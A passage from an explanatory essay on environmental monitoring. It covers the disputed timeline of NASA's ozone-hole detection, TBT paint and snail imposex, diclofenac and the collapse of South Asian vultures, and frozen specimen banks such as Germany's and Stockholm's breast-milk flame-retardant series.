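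*What did NASA know? and when did they know it?* (Gavin, 2017), a post by the climate scientist Gavin Schmidt, reports that the South Pole readings were wrong because the staff had read the wrong channels on their instrument. The station's scientists withdrew the figures in 1986, but the station had already sent NASA new readings directly in October 1984, and these agreed with the satellite. That December, the NASA team submitted an abstract on the low ozone of October 1983 and 1984 to a conference in Prague. Bhartia showed the first satellite map of the hole there in August 1985, three months after the *Nature* paper.

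The abstract is the best evidence in the dispute because it was written before the British paper came out. It rules out the claim that NASA noticed nothing until then. Shanklin's group sent its paper to *Nature* around Christmas 1984, so the two teams were within weeks of each other.

### Farman's version

Farman remembered it differently in an interview for the British Library, which a reader quotes below Gavin's post. He said that NASA's software had flagged about 70% of the data one October, and that no one had been told because somebody had forgotten to make the program report how much it was rejecting. He complained that NASA would spend millions of dollars on a satellite but would not pay one person to look at the results. But he added that NASA had deleted nothing, so its scientists could go back to the readings.

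By his account, NASA knew of the low values in about January 1985, which is later than Bhartia and McPeters claim but still before the *Nature* paper. Lambright's history is closer to Farman on what the scientists first thought. When Robert Watson, who ran NASA's ozone research, asked the satellite team why it had not spotted the hole, the scientists said they had assumed that all the odd readings were errors. Shanklin, in his library essay, also says they had not looked at the rejected data.

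Some of these statements can be reconciled, since the team may have assumed an error in the summer of 1984 and changed its mind that autumn. But Farman's claim that no one was told contradicts Bhartia and McPeters, who write that NASA's data managers quickly reported the problem to the science team. This account is hard to check. Bhartia and McPeters belonged to the team, so they were in a position to know, but they also had a reputation to defend and were writing more than thirty years later.

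The accounts disagree on details too. Bhartia and McPeters date the processing to June 1984 and Gavin dates it to August, while according to Norton's interview NASA identified the hole in July. Gavin puts the threshold for flagging at 180 DU. Bhartia and McPeters mention only values far outside 200–650 DU, which could mean the same thing. Gavin also writes that nobody had observed less than 200 DU before 1983. Bhartia and McPeters say a low reading alone did not surprise them because satellites had recorded 200 DU over Antarctica as far back as 1970. Bhartia told Hansen (2012), in *Discovering the ozone hole*, that there were hints in the data in 1981 and that the hole was clear by about 1983. If so, the flags cannot fully explain the delay.

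A range check could not have caught most of the decline. October ozone at Halley fell from about 300 DU to 200 DU before it went below the range of the standard profiles, and readings between those values would have passed as normal. Detecting the decline required comparing October readings from different years. Shanklin suggested to Norton that people who process data as it arrives tend to look at the current figures and not at those from ten years earlier. Because of the backlog, Shanklin had to process both.

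### Letters that went astray

In October 1983 Shanklin wrote to NASA's Wallops Island centre in Virginia. He reported values of about 200 DU at Halley, asked whether satellites confirmed them, and wondered whether the 1982 eruption of the Mexican volcano El Chichón was responsible. Wallops worked with balloons and rockets. A manager replied in November that he had passed the letter to a colleague, but there is no record that the colleague contacted the satellite team at NASA's Goddard centre in Maryland.

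According to Lambright, Farman wrote to Goddard and got no answer. In a 2018 comment on Gavin's post, however, Shanklin said that he had written separately to the Satellite Ozone Analysis Center, which collected the Halley readings for checking satellites, and that this was the letter nobody answered. Neither letter could have produced a quick confirmation, because NASA did not process the relevant data until the following June.

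The missing Halley data probably mattered more. The survey had not sent its readings to the Canadian archive, so when Bhartia's team looked for a ground station in mid-1984, the team found only the faulty figures from the South Pole. With the Halley readings, the team might have confirmed the hole some four months sooner.

Shigeru Chubachi, a Japanese scientist, had also measured unusually low ozone, at the Syowa station in the spring of 1982. He presented his results at a conference in Greece in 1984. According to Martin Heimann, another reader of Gavin's post, people there told Chubachi to check his calibration. The results appeared in conference proceedings that few people read. Shanklin thought Chubachi could not have drawn a firm conclusion because the Japanese record had gaps and Syowa was in a worse position for observing the hole. A single low spring could have been a chance event,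 but Halley's record covered nearly thirty springs.

### What a filter can reject

A satellite produces far more readings than people can inspect, and some of them are wrong. Shanklin's own programs had to catch typing errors, clocks set to the wrong time and digits that observers had swapped. Without a filter, a monitoring programme would constantly raise false alarms. But designers set a filter's limits according to what they think can happen, so the filter is least reliable when something new happens.

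NASA had good reason to wait for another measurement before trusting its satellite's low ozone readings, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose a failing sensor is at first 50 times as likely as a real collapse of the ozone layer. The team then notices that the low readings all come from Antarctica in spring, while the rest of the world looks normal. If a real collapse is 200 times as likely as a fault to produce that pattern, the odds become $200/50$, or 4 to 1 in favour of a real loss. Then a trusted ground station at the South Pole reports normal ozone. If such a report is 20 times as likely when the satellite is wrong, the odds drop to $4/20$, or 5 to 1 against a real loss. The station's report was mistaken, and that mistake made the wait necessary.

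This arithmetic also shows why it matters to count rejected readings and map them. An analyst can conclude very little from one reading of 150 DU, but a jump in the rejection rate, confined to one place and season, is strong evidence that either the instrument or the atmosphere has changed. Producing the count takes almost no effort, and Farman complained that nobody had made the program report it.

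NASA also kept the flagged readings, without which it could not have mapped the ozone for October 1983. Independent instruments helped because a deteriorating satellite and a Dobson spectrophotometer fail in different ways. Gavin blames poor communication between separate groups more than blind trust in software, and the dates mostly support his view. He thinks real-time satellite data and email would bring the groups together much faster today.

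It is unclear how much the delay mattered. In *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole*, UKRI, Britain's public research funder, cites an estimate by the consultancy Deloitte that without the British discovery the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty limiting CFCs, would have come five to ten years later. That estimate is hard to reconcile with the Prague abstract, because NASA was about to report the hole. Gavin expects that NASA, the South Pole group or the Japanese would soon have reported it, with much the same effect. Governments had also agreed a framework treaty on ozone in March 1985, before the *Nature* paper appeared.

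The Halley ozone series was begun for meteorology and later used to study pollution. It is weaker support for open-ended monitoring, because the observers measured one substance by one method, and newspapers were already reporting a hazard to ozone. It does show the value of continuing when nothing seems to be happening, since the British Antarctic Survey considered stopping the measurements in the early 1980s to save money.

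### CFC-11, and the record since

Scientists also track the gases that destroy ozone. *Observing the atmospheric evolution of ozone-depleting substances* (Reimann, Elkins and colleagues, 2018) describes the monitoring networks they use. In 2018 researchers reported an unexpected rise in emissions of one of the gases, CFC-11, although the treaty had phased out its production worldwide by 2010.

The amount of CFC-11 in the air was still falling at the time, but too slowly. If $C$ is the concentration, $\tau$ the average time a molecule survives and $E$ the amount that emissions add each year, then

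$$\frac{dC}{dt} = E - \frac{C}{\tau}$$

The gas has a lifetime of 50 years, so without emissions its concentration should fall by about 2% a year. If it falls by only 1%, emissions must be replacing half of what the atmosphere destroys. Some of those emissions could be leaks from old refrigerators and foam, but emissions rose when they should have been dwindling, which pointed to new production.

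Investigators linked the rise to insulating foam in China. The Chinese government acted, and by about 2021 Shanklin had told UKRI that the decline was back on track. The monitoring that detected the rise was targeted, since the treaty named the gas and chemists knew roughly how fast it should disappear. They had kept measuring it after many people considered the problem solved.

The ozone record at Halley reached its seventieth year in 2026, with gaps in 2016 and 2017 that the British Antarctic Survey filled with satellite data. These data agree well with the Dobson readings. The Survey projects that the last ozone hole will occur in 2070 if it fits a straight line to the yearly minimum values, or in 2035 if it fits a curve, with very large errors. In the Survey's podcast *Discovering a hole in the ozone layer*, the atmospheric chemist Lucy Carpenter says that the layer is recovering but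 that climate change and extreme wildfires could hinder its recovery.

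## From noticing a harm to naming its cause: sea snails and vultures

The readings from Halley showed that ozone had fallen, but it took two expeditions to establish that chlorine from CFCs was responsible. Researchers have to count the same thing in the same way at two dates to detect a decline, but to identify its cause they also have to compare places, animals or doses that differ in the suspected cause and little else. A series of counts rarely contains that comparison.

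Investigators can use several kinds of evidence to link a harm to its cause. A symptom may be so unusual that few causes could produce it. The harm may be worst where exposure is highest. In an experiment, exposing healthy animals to the suspected cause may reproduce the harm, and a known mechanism may explain how the damage occurs. Any of these can mislead on its own. Harbours, for example, contain sewage and oil as well as ships' paint, so harm that increases closer to a harbour could come from any of them.

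### Male organs on female snails

In 1970 S. J. M. Blaber reported that some female dogwhelks in Plymouth Sound, in south-west England, had grown a penis. Dogwhelks are predatory snails that live on rocky shores. The growths were much more common near the harbour than further away. At about the same time B. S. Smith described the same condition, called imposex, in mud-snails near harbours on the east coast of the United States. Severely affected females cannot reproduce.

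*Tributyltin (TBT) antifoulants*, a chapter by Santillo, Johnston and Langston in the European Environment Agency's 2001 volume, traces the effect to TBT, a tin compound that paint makers added to hull paint to kill barnacles and weed, which slow a ship and raise its fuel use. Makers began using it in the 1960s to strengthen copper paints, and sales rose steeply in the 1970s. Blaber and Smith therefore saw the effect when TBT paints were still new, but nobody identified TBT as the cause until the early 1980s.

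Toxicologists were already testing TBT in the 1970s. OSPAR, the commission that oversees the treaty protecting the north-east Atlantic, reports in *Status and Trends in the Levels of Imposex in Marine Gastropods* that the toxicologists looked for deaths over a short period and so missed a slow, non-lethal effect. Their tests suggested that TBT had no effect below the range of micrograms per litre. Imposex begins at a few nanograms per litre, roughly a thousandth as much, which chemists of the 1970s could not reliably measure.

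### The oysters of Arcachon

Arcachon Bay, on France's Atlantic coast, produced 10,000–15,000 tonnes of oysters a year until the mid-1970s. It was also popular with sailors, and the number of boats doubled to about 15,000 by the start of the 1980s. Observers first saw imposex there in 1970 in the oyster drill, a snail that preys on oysters, and the drill soon almost disappeared from the bay. Growers considered the drill a pest, and Santillo and colleagues doubt that its loss alone would have led to much action.

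The oysters spawned normally in the summer of 1976, but few larvae survived, and the same thing kept happening into the 1980s. Some adults grew ball-shaped shells, which made them unsaleable. By 1981 production had fallen to 3,000 tonnes.

France banned TBT paint on boats under 25 metres long in 1982, before chemists had published a reliable survey of TBT in the bay's water. Coastal Wiki calls this a rare example of the precautionary principle, whereas Santillo and colleagues argue that none of the actions taken on TBT up to 2001 were precautionary. Both are partly right, because the French government had plenty of evidence of the harm but incomplete evidence of its cause.

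### How much TBT it took

British growers also failed when they tried to introduce Pacific oysters in the early 1980s, and people at first blamed fine sediment. In 1983 M. J. Waldock and J. E. Thain linked the failures to TBT. G. W. Bryan, P. E. Gibbs and colleagues then surveyed dogwhelks around south-west England, where earlier records gave them a baseline. In 1986 they reported imposex in every population, most severely near boats and shipping.

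They also found that imposex rose with the amount of organotin (the family of tin compounds that includes TBT) in the snails' tissues. This is better evidence than distance from a harbour, because sewage and oil do not leave organotin in a snail. Imposex in Plymouth Sound had also increased over the same period as the use of TBT paint.

In 1988 Gibbs and colleagues reported that female snails became sterile at 3–5 nanograms of TBT per litre. At 10 nanograms, nearly all were affected, and at higher concentrations some developed testes. In 1985 the British government had set a target of 20 nanograms per litre to protect marine life, at least four times the sterilising concentration, and summer levels in marinas regularly exceeded 100. In 1989 the government replaced the target with a standard of 2 nanograms per litre.

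### What the odd symptom was worth

Almost nothing besides organotins makes a female snail grow a penis. If the dogwhelks had only become scarce, investigators would have had to consider cold winters, disease, silt and every chemical in the harbour. Santillo and colleagues credit this specific symptom with early acceptance that TBT was the cause, even though paint manufacturers challenged the restrictions. The symptom also partly made up for poor instruments, because once biologists knew the connection, they could map TBT pollution by examining snails, even where the concentration was too low for chemists to detect.

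But nobody knew in 1970 that the symptom was specific to organotins. Biologists learned that from the same experiments and surveys that identified the cause, so the symptom did little to shorten the first decade of the search. It did shorten the argument that followed. With PCBs, that argument had lasted for years because the manufacturer could dispute where the residues came from.

### From marinas to the open sea

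Britain banned the retail sale of TBT paint for small boats in 1987, the United States introduced restrictions in 1988, and a European directive followed in 1989. Regulators exempted large ships because these ships supposedly spent most of their time far from shore. But in 1988 Waldock and colleagues estimated that cleaning a single naval frigate released about 100 grams of TBT into the water, or almost a kilogram including paint chips. By 1994 researchers had found imposex in whelks in the open North Sea, and more of it where shipping was heavier.

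The International Maritime Organization adopted a worldwide convention in 2001, and it came into force in 2008. Recovery had started long before that in some places. Arcachon's oyster growers were back in business by the mid-1980s, and TBT in the bay's water fell from 900 nanograms per litre (measured as tin) in 1983 to under 100 in 1985. Even so, ten years after the French ban, parts of the bay still had enough TBT to cause imposex in sensitive species. TBT can last for years in mud, and ships were still bringing more. In Portugal, which banned the paint on small boats in 1993, snails along the coast had shown no recovery by 2000.

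### Too many vultures to count

The white-rumped vulture was possibly the world's most common large bird of prey in the 1980s. *The race to prevent the extinction of South Asian vultures* (Pain, Bowden and colleagues, 2008) reports that vultures were so numerous in parts of India that they endangered aircraft. The birds lived mainly on dead livestock. Hindu beliefs prohibit the slaughter of cows in much of the region, so when animals died naturally, farmers left them in the open or took them to carcass dumps.

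The Bombay Natural History Society was monitoring birds of prey at Keoladeo National Park in Rajasthan, India. The park had between 244 and 353 white-rumped vulture nests in the 1980s and none by the 1999–2000 breeding season. Frank and Sudarshan (2024) report in *The Social Costs of Keystone Species Collapse* that when the society's Vibhu Prakash shared the findings, colleagues described similar declines that they had assumed were limited to their own sites.

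Counts from one park could not show whether the decline was national, but the society happened to have surveyed birds of prey across much of India between 1991 and 1993, by driving set routes. Its surveyors had thought vultures too numerous to count in full, so they recorded only groups of five or more. In 2000 the society repeated the routes, counted every vulture, and still found 96% fewer white-rumped vultures and 92% fewer long-billed vultures. The real losses must have been greater, because the first survey had left out single birds and small groups. Prakash, Bishwakarma and colleagues reported in *The Population Decline of Gyps Vultures in India and Nepal Has Slowed* (2012) that by 2007 white-rumped vultures were at 0.1% of their numbers in the early 1990s.

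The vulture case is a better example of open-ended monitoring than PCBs or the ozone hole. The surveyors had no hypothesis about vultures and were so sure the birds were abundant that they skimped on counting them, yet their records showed how large the collapse was.

The counts also narrowed the search for a cause. If $N_t$ is the number of adults in year $t$, $s$ the share that survive the year and $r$ the number of new adults for each existing one, then

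$$\frac{N_{t+1}}{N_t} = s + r$$

About 95% of adult large vultures normally survive each year, so if they stopped breeding altogether, the population would shrink by only about 5% a year. White-rumped vultures in Pakistan were declining by about 50% a year. Because breeding can only add birds, at least half the adults must have been dying each year. Pain and colleagues reasoned that the most frequent cause of death would explain the decline.

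### An epidemic that wasn't

Biologists often diagnose a decline by comparing the shrinking population with a healthy one, as they could with the snails on cleaner shores away from Plymouth harbour. They could not do this for the vultures, which were disappearing throughout the subcontinent and survived elsewhere only as a small remnant in Cambodia.

Many investigators suspected an infection. Cunningham and colleagues (2003), in *Indian vultures*, judged it the most tenable hypothesis after examining 28 carcasses. Birds of all ages were dying, and sick vultures sat with drooping necks for about 30 days before death. A 1999 paper blaming pesticides had already been withdrawn just before publication because people thought a virus was responsible, according to Chemistry World's *Researchers blame bird deaths on vet drug*.

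The suspicion of an epidemic was reasonable because the decline appeared in many places within a few years, among birds that feed in crowds. A new product reaching shops across the region in those same years could also produce this pattern. Investigators found previously unknown microbes in the vultures, including a herpes virus, but nothing connected them to the decline.

Conservation law required permits to collect dead vultures, and these took so long that carcasses rotted or scavengers removed them. Between February 2000 and June 2001, the Indian team obtained only eight carcasses. Six had visceral gout, a deposit of uric acid crystals on the internal organs.

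### From gout to a painkiller

A second team, Oaks, Gilbert and colleagues (2004), had more carcasses to examine. In *Diclofenac residues as the cause of vulture population decline in Pakistan*, they examined 259 dead vultures from 2000 to 2002 and found visceral gout in 85% of them. Visceral gout in birds usually follows kidney failure, which can result from infection, poison or metabolic disease, so it was a much less specific clue to the cause than imposex.

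The team studied 42 fresh carcasses in detail. In the birds with gout, the kidney damage was sudden and severe, without consistent signs of infection, so a poison seemed most likely. The team tested for lead, mercury, cadmium, arsenic, PCBs and several families of pesticide, as well as avian influenza and West Nile virus. None of these commonly suspected causes explained the deaths, and testing more birds for them would not have helped. Researchers investigating coho salmon deaths in American streams later had a similar problem, until they traced the deaths to a tyre chemical.

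Because the vultures ate dead livestock, the team asked 74 vets and drug sellers which veterinary drugs were both toxic to kidneys and absorbed by mouth. Only diclofenac, a common painkiller, met both criteria. The chemists then found diclofenac residues in the kidneys of all 25 vultures tested that had died of kidney failure, and in none of 13 others.

Such a clean split is very unlikely to be due to chance. There are $\binom{38}{13}$, or about 5.4 billion, ways to choose which 13 of 38 birds have no residue, and only one matches the gout exactly. But the correlation does not show whether the drug caused the kidney failure. If most vultures swallowed some diclofenac and healthy kidneys cleared it quickly, residues might remain only in birds whose kidneys had failed for another reason.

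Experiments on captive birds ruled that out. Three of four vultures given diclofenac by mouth died of kidney failure within 36–58 hours. The team then fed 20 healthy vultures meat from treated buffalo or goats, and gave six others untreated meat. Oaks and colleagues report these results:

| Estimated dose (mg per kg of body weight) | Vultures | Deaths from kidney failure |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 6 | 0 |
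| 0.007–0.24 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.55–0.60 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.82–0.94 | 10 | 10 |

Deaths rose with dose, and the damaged kidneys looked the same under the microscope as those of wild birds. The pattern was less consistent at low doses, where one vulture died after an estimated 0.007 mg/kg and another survived 0.24 mg/kg. Either the birds varied greatly in sensitivity or the estimates were rough.

The experiments were strong enough to identify the drug as the cause, even though its mechanism was only partly understood. Uric acid in the blood of two birds rose at least fourteenfold within a day of a dose, which explains the gout, but Washington State Magazine's *An environmental mystery is solved but answer points to larger concerns* (2004) notes that nobody knew why vultures were so sensitive to the drug.

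*Diclofenac poisoning is widespread in declining vulture populations across the Indian subcontinent* (2004) supplied evidence that diclofenac was killing vultures outside Pakistan, which earlier work had not proved. A high proportion of dead birds from India and Nepal had the same combination of gout and diclofenac residues.

### How few carcasses it takes

A drug can kill the vultures that ingest it and still be too rare to destroy the species. In *Diclofenac poisoning as a cause of vulture population declines*, Green, Newton and colleagues (2004) modelled what proportion of carcasses would have to be contaminated with diclofenac to cause declines of 22–50% a year, and concluded that fewer than 1% would be enough.

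A simplified calculation shows why. Let $s_0$ be normal survival, $c$ the share of carcasses that carry a lethal dose, and $m$ the number of carcasses a vulture feeds on in a year. Annual survival is then

$$s = s_0(1-c)^m$$

Suppose a vulture feeds on a new carcass every three days, so $m$ is about 122. With $s_0$ at 0.95, survival falls to 0.5 when $c$ is about 0.5%, or one carcass in 190. The risk at each meal is small, but the vulture faces it more than a hundred times a year. Many birds also share each carcass, so one treated cow can poison a whole flock.

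*Effectiveness of Action in India to Reduce Exposure of Gyps Vultures* reports that, before the ban, surveyors found diclofenac in an estimated 10.8% of livestock carcasses in India. Many of those carcasses would not have contained a lethal dose. But Pain and colleagues conclude from surveys and modelling that the contamination was enough to be the sole cause of the vultures' decline.

### Why a livestock trial could not show it

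Diclofenac had been sold as a human medicine since 1973. Farmers in India began giving it to livestock in about 1994, after a patent expired and cheap versions appeared. It relieved the animals' pain and did not harm them. Even a large, careful safety trial on cattle would have missed the danger, because the harm occurred in a different species after the cow had died.

The European Environment Agency's warning signs, such as slow breakdown and wide spread, would not have identified diclofenac as a hazard either. Animals eliminate drugs like diclofenac quickly, and Oaks and colleagues think it unlikely to build up in vultures. To be poisoned, a vulture had to eat an animal that had been treated shortly before death. That was rare in most countries but common in one where farmers gave the drug to sick cattle and left the carcasses for vultures.

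The harm diclofenac did to vultures was partly foreseeable. Related drugs were known to damage the kidneys of chickens, cranes and quail, which was reason to test diclofenac on birds, and a trial on scavengers would probably have revealed the problem. But drug residues had never before been linked to major ecological damage, and no regulator was asking about scavengers.

### Did people die as well?

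The economists Frank and Sudarshan investigated whether losing the vultures had caused human deaths. Without vultures, carcasses rotted in the open or ended up in rivers. Dogs and rats ate some of the meat, but they are less thorough scavengers and can spread rabies and other diseases.

India had no vulture counts by district from before the collapse, so the economists used maps of each species' range to identify districts that had suited vultures. They compared death rates in these districts with rates in less suitable ones, before and after farmers adopted the drug. If $H$ and $L$ are average death rates in districts of high and low suitability, the estimate is

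$$(H_{\text{after}} - H_{\text{before}}) - (L_{\text{after}} - L_{\text{before}})$$

Subtracting the change in the low-suitability districts removes the effect of anything that affected both groups equally, such as a national vaccination campaign. The main sample was 153 districts with complete death records from 1988 to 2005. In the study's preferred version, vulture districts had 0.48 extra deaths per 1,000 people a year in 2000–2005, equal to 4.7% of the national death rate before the collapse.

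The estimate depends on the assumption that death rates in the two groups would otherwise have changed in parallel, as they did from 1988 to 1993. But only 41% of people in the vulture districts could read in 1991, compared with 55% in the others. Official registers also missed about half of all deaths, so better registration in the vulture districts could look like a rise in mortality. The economists allowed for this by giving each state its own trend, which lowered the estimate from 1.26 to 0.48.

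The estimate shrinks further in a larger sample of 324 districts. With the same allowance for state trends, it falls to 0.26 extra deaths per 1,000, and the margin of error includes zero. In urban areas alone, it stays at about 0.65 and is clearly above zero. The effect should be strongest in towns, because carcass dumps are often on their outskirts. Faecal bacteria in urban water more than doubled in vulture districts relative to the others, and national sales of rabies vaccine rose after 1996. The evidence for extra deaths in towns is therefore much better than the evidence for the national figure.

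The economists estimate 104,386 extra deaths a year, which they value at $69.4 billion. They relate this total to a sample population of 430 million, but at 0.48 extra deaths per 1,000 people it implies a population of about 217 million, presumably those who lived in the vulture districts.

### Animals as sentinels

A sentinel is an animal whose illness gives people early warning of a hazard to themselves or to something they value. OSPAR (2014) describes marine molluscs this way because they react to TBT at very low concentrations. The oyster drill was a good sentinel at Arcachon because TBT caused it to develop imposex six years before the same chemical caused the oysters to fail. Nobody acted on the warning because nobody knew what it meant, and the growers were glad to be rid of the drill.

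Vultures fit the idea less well. Diclofenac remains one of the most widely used painkillers in human medicine, and the birds' deaths were not a sign that it was poisoning people. If Frank and Sudarshan are right, the danger to people came from the birds' disappearance. Someone who considered only whether the drug might also poison people would have been correctly reassured, but would have missed the sanitation problem.

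### Bans and counts up to 2026

India, Nepal and Pakistan banned veterinary diclofenac in 2006. Farmers and vets could still use the human version, which came in vials big enough to treat a cow, so India banned large vials in 2015. *Spotlight on Asia's vultures 20 years after game-changing drug ban*, from the British bird charity RSPB, reports that Indian companies still make and distribute them. Undercover visits to pharmacies between 2012 and 2024 also showed diclofenac was still reaching livestock, according to *The continued threat of toxic NSAIDs to critically endangered Gyps vultures* (2025).

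Some farmers switched to other drugs that also kill vultures. *From Progress to Priorities*, from the CMS Raptors MOU, an international agreement on birds of prey, reports that India and Bangladesh have now banned three of these drugs: aceclofenac, ketoprofen and nimesulide. Nepal has decided to do the same. Meloxicam and tolfenamic acid are safe substitutes, but *The Vulture Emergency* (2026), a factsheet from the World Organisation for Animal Health (WOAH), warns that the toxicity of other widely used drugs of this type is unknown. The RSPB still describes testing new veterinary drugs on vultures before licensing as a campaign goal.

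The Wildlife Institute of India (2025) published the first systematic national count of nests, made between 2023 and 2025. The institute estimates that there are 2,058–2,758 breeding adults of the Indian vulture, 1,780–1,890 of the white-rumped vulture and 40 of the slender-billed vulture. Surveyors found nests at 120 of 425 sites recorded in earlier literature. Road counts suggest that numbers in India have been roughly stable since about 2007, at a very low level.

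In Nepal, campaigners persuaded vets, pharmacists and farmers to give up diclofenac, and by 2012 it was no longer available, according to the University of Cambridge's *How Nepal's vultures made remarkable recovery*. The British Ornithologists' Union reports that white-rumped vultures there have since increased by 12.7% a year, which would multiply the population almost fivefold by 2025. Survival and breeding within Nepal could account for this growth without immigration from India. This adds to the case against diclofenac, because vulture numbers recovered in Nepal after the drug disappeared but stayed low in India, where it remained on sale.

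### From first sign to restriction

| | TBT and marine snails | Diclofenac and vultures |
|---|---|---|
| First reports of harm | 1970 | 1996 |
| Cause named | Early 1980s | 2004 |
| First national ban | 1982, on small boats in France | 2006, on veterinary use in India, Nepal and Pakistan |
| Later restrictions | 1987 in Britain, 2008 worldwide | 2015 on large vials in India, then bans on related drugs |

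The first restriction to protect sea snails took about 12 years, and a worldwide one took 38. For vultures, identifying the cause took about eight years and banning it took two more. By Watson's account, the Pakistan team needed nearly three years, which means much of the delay came before anyone had a good supply of fresh carcasses. Governments acted fairly quickly once they knew the cause and had a substitute, but a population that halves every year has only 0.4% of its birds left after eight years.

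## Stored samples that can be analysed for hazards recognised later

An environmental specimen bank is a store of samples, such as fish, eggs, leaves or blood, that staff collect regularly and freeze so that chemists can analyse them later. If someone had frozen a few vulture kidneys every year through the 1990s, chemists could have tested them for diclofenac as soon as anyone suspected the drug, without waiting for fresh carcasses, and seen in which year it first appeared.

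Old measurements cover only the substances that someone chose to measure, but chemists can analyse a frozen sample later for others. Germany's federal environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt, runs a national sample bank. According to the bank's current plan, *Umweltprobenbank des Bundes Konzeption 2023* (2023), chemists can use old samples to look for substances that were unknown, unmeasurable or considered unimportant when the samples were collected. In the 1970s, for example, nobody could measure TBT well enough.

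Collectors still have to decide in advance which species to sample, where and in which season to sample it, and which organ to keep. Each decision limits the questions that researchers can later use the sample to answer.

### Choosing what to freeze

The German bank collects environmental samples in 14 areas, including the Rhine and the Elbe, the Wadden Sea coast, farmland, forests and the cities around Leipzig. Planners looked for places that resembled the surrounding region and were likely to keep the same land use for decades. Contracts with the landowners guarantee access.

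In each area, collectors take species from several levels of the food chain. On the Wadden Sea coast they gather seaweed, mussels, eelpout (a fish) and herring gull eggs. The species have to be common, easy to identify and inclined to stay in one place, so that a chemical found in them probably came from that area. The Federal Environment Agency's *German Environmental Specimen Bank* (2008), an earlier version of the plan in English, also lists "sufficient resistance to pollutants" as a criterion. This helps keep the series unbroken, but it makes collectors less likely to sample animals like the dogwhelk, in which harm is likely to appear first, so the bank is better suited to recording exposure than damage.

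Written procedures cover every type of sample. Collectors take gull eggs in April and May, and livers from yearling roe deer in May and June. They gather Wadden Sea mussels every two months and mix them into one annual sample, because pollutant levels in mussels change with the season. The 2023 plan specifies what to collect at each site every year until 2033.

Every year, 100–150 students in each of four university towns give blood and a full day's urine and answer a long questionnaire about their diet and habits. The students are meant to represent young adults with no special exposure at work, so their samples are of little use for studying factory workers or babies.

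Sweden has an older and more varied collection. According to the Swedish Museum of Natural History's *About ESB*, collectors have sampled some species at the same places every year since the mid-1960s. The museum's *Museum Specimen Loan Policy for Scientific Purposes* (2026) reports that the collection holds tissue from around 450,000 individuals. These include bears, wolves and lynx as well as fish, mussels and seabird eggs, partly because Swedish law makes certain rare animals state property when they die.

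### Keeping the samples unchanged

Collectors for the German Environmental Specimen Bank freeze samples on site, and the samples stay frozen. In clean-air cabins, staff grind the frozen material in a precooled mill, mix the powder and divide it into about 200 portions, which the bank says weigh about 10 grams each. Mixing makes the portions nearly identical, so chemists who open one in 2026 and another in 2046 are testing the same material. However, it also prevents them from telling whether one fish in the batch was far more polluted than the rest.

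The portions then go into tanks at about −150°C, in the cold gas above liquid nitrogen. *Storage of Environmental Samples under Cryogenic Conditions* (Rüdel and Weingärtner, 2008) explains that ice crystals stop growing below about −130°C and that chemical reactions almost cease. The nitrogen also keeps out oxygen, which would react with the sample. To limit contamination, the bank uses steel, aluminium and glass containers and passes the building's air through activated carbon.

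Keeping the samples frozen takes constant work. A 1,400-litre tank in normal use loses about 20 litres of liquid nitrogen a day. Alarms send text messages to staff on standby, and at least six people have to be trained for this duty. The 2008 plan called for 15% of each year's samples to be kept at a second location in case of an accident.

The Swedish museum stores most of its samples at −25°C and some at −80°C, and keeps feathers, bones and eggshells dry at room temperature. At −25°C, ice crystals can still grow and chemical reactions continue slowly. Stable chemicals such as PCBs should last for decades at that temperature, but less stable ones may not.

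### Flame retardants in Stockholm milk

PBDEs (polybrominated diphenyl ethers) are flame retardants that manufacturers added to plastics, foam and textiles. They resemble PCBs but contain bromine instead of chlorine, and like PCBs, they collect in fat. Each version has a number, such as BDE-47, which has four bromine atoms, or BDE-209, which has ten.

Scientists first reported PBDEs in Swedish fish in the early 1980s. When chemists later analysed stored breast milk from Stockholm, they found that total PBDEs had risen from 0.07 to 4.02 nanograms per gram of milk fat between 1972 and 1997. The concentration doubled every four to five years, while PCBs and DDT in Swedish milk were falling.

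Fängström, Strid and Bergman (2005), in *Temporal trends of brominated flame retardants in milk from Stockholm mothers, 1980-2004*, continued the series and added another flame retardant, HBCDD. They took milk from 14 dates between 1980 and 2004. For each date they mixed equal amounts from many mothers into a pool, with about 100 mothers in each of the two earliest pools and 15–20 in each of the others. They matched the pools roughly by the mothers' age and by how many were nursing a first child. These are some of their results, in nanograms per gram of milk fat:

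| Year | BDE-47 | BDE-99 | BDE-153 | HBCDD |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1980 | 0.12 | 0.060 | 0.037 | 0.084 |
| 1990, first pool | 0.55 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| 1990, second pool | 1.0 | 0.62 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| 1995 | 2.1 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| 1999 | 2.1 | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.37 |
| 2001 | 1.8 | 0.57 | 1.3 | 0.54 |
| 2004 | 0.93 | 0.26 | 0.92 | 0.39 |

BDE-47 levels rose more than seventeenfold by 1995, then fell by more than half by 2004. BDE-153 levels kept rising until about 2000, and it was unclear whether they had begun to fall. A single figure for all PBDEs would have hidden this difference. Fängström and colleagues could not explain the difference, but BDE-153 may break down more slowly or form from BDE-209.

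The two pools from 1990 each contained milk from 20 mothers of similar age, yet one had almost twice as much BDE-47 as the other. A twofold difference between two years could therefore be largely due to chance. The fall after 1999 is only slightly larger than that, but the five values from 1999 to 2004 (2.1, 1.8, 1.4, 1.2 and 0.93) decrease at every step. If there were no trend, five values would fall in that order only once in $5! = 120$ times. The true probability is somewhat higher, because the run starts from a peak that is visible only in hindsight.

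### One method for every year

With an archive, a laboratory can measure decades of samples in a few weeks. This removes a common source of error. Suppose that the reading for year $t$ is $M_t = b_t C_t$, where $C_t$ is the true concentration and $b_t$ is the laboratory's error, equal to 1 if the method is perfect. The measured change from 1980 to 2004 is then

$$\frac{M_{2004}}{M_{1980}} = \frac{b_{2004}}{b_{1980}} \times \frac{C_{2004}}{C_{1980}}$$

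If chemists analyse each sample in the year it was collected, instruments and staff change between analyses, so the two $b$ terms differ and part of the apparent trend comes from the laboratory. When all the samples are analysed together, $b$ should be the same for every year and cancel out, so the trend can be right even if the method reads 20% too high.

Storage introduces its own error because older samples have had longer to deteriorate. If a frozen sample loses 1% of a chemical each year, only $0.99^{24} \approx 79\%$ remains after 24 years. A concentration that had never changed would then appear to have risen by 27% over those 24 years.

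Loss in storage can't explain the Stockholm results. The milk would have had to lose about 17% of its BDE-47 a year to produce the rise between 1980 and 1995, and such losses would not produce the decline after 1999. Fängström and colleagues also reanalysed some pooled samples that other chemists had measured years earlier with different methods and instruments, and the results agreed well.

### Eagles from three countries

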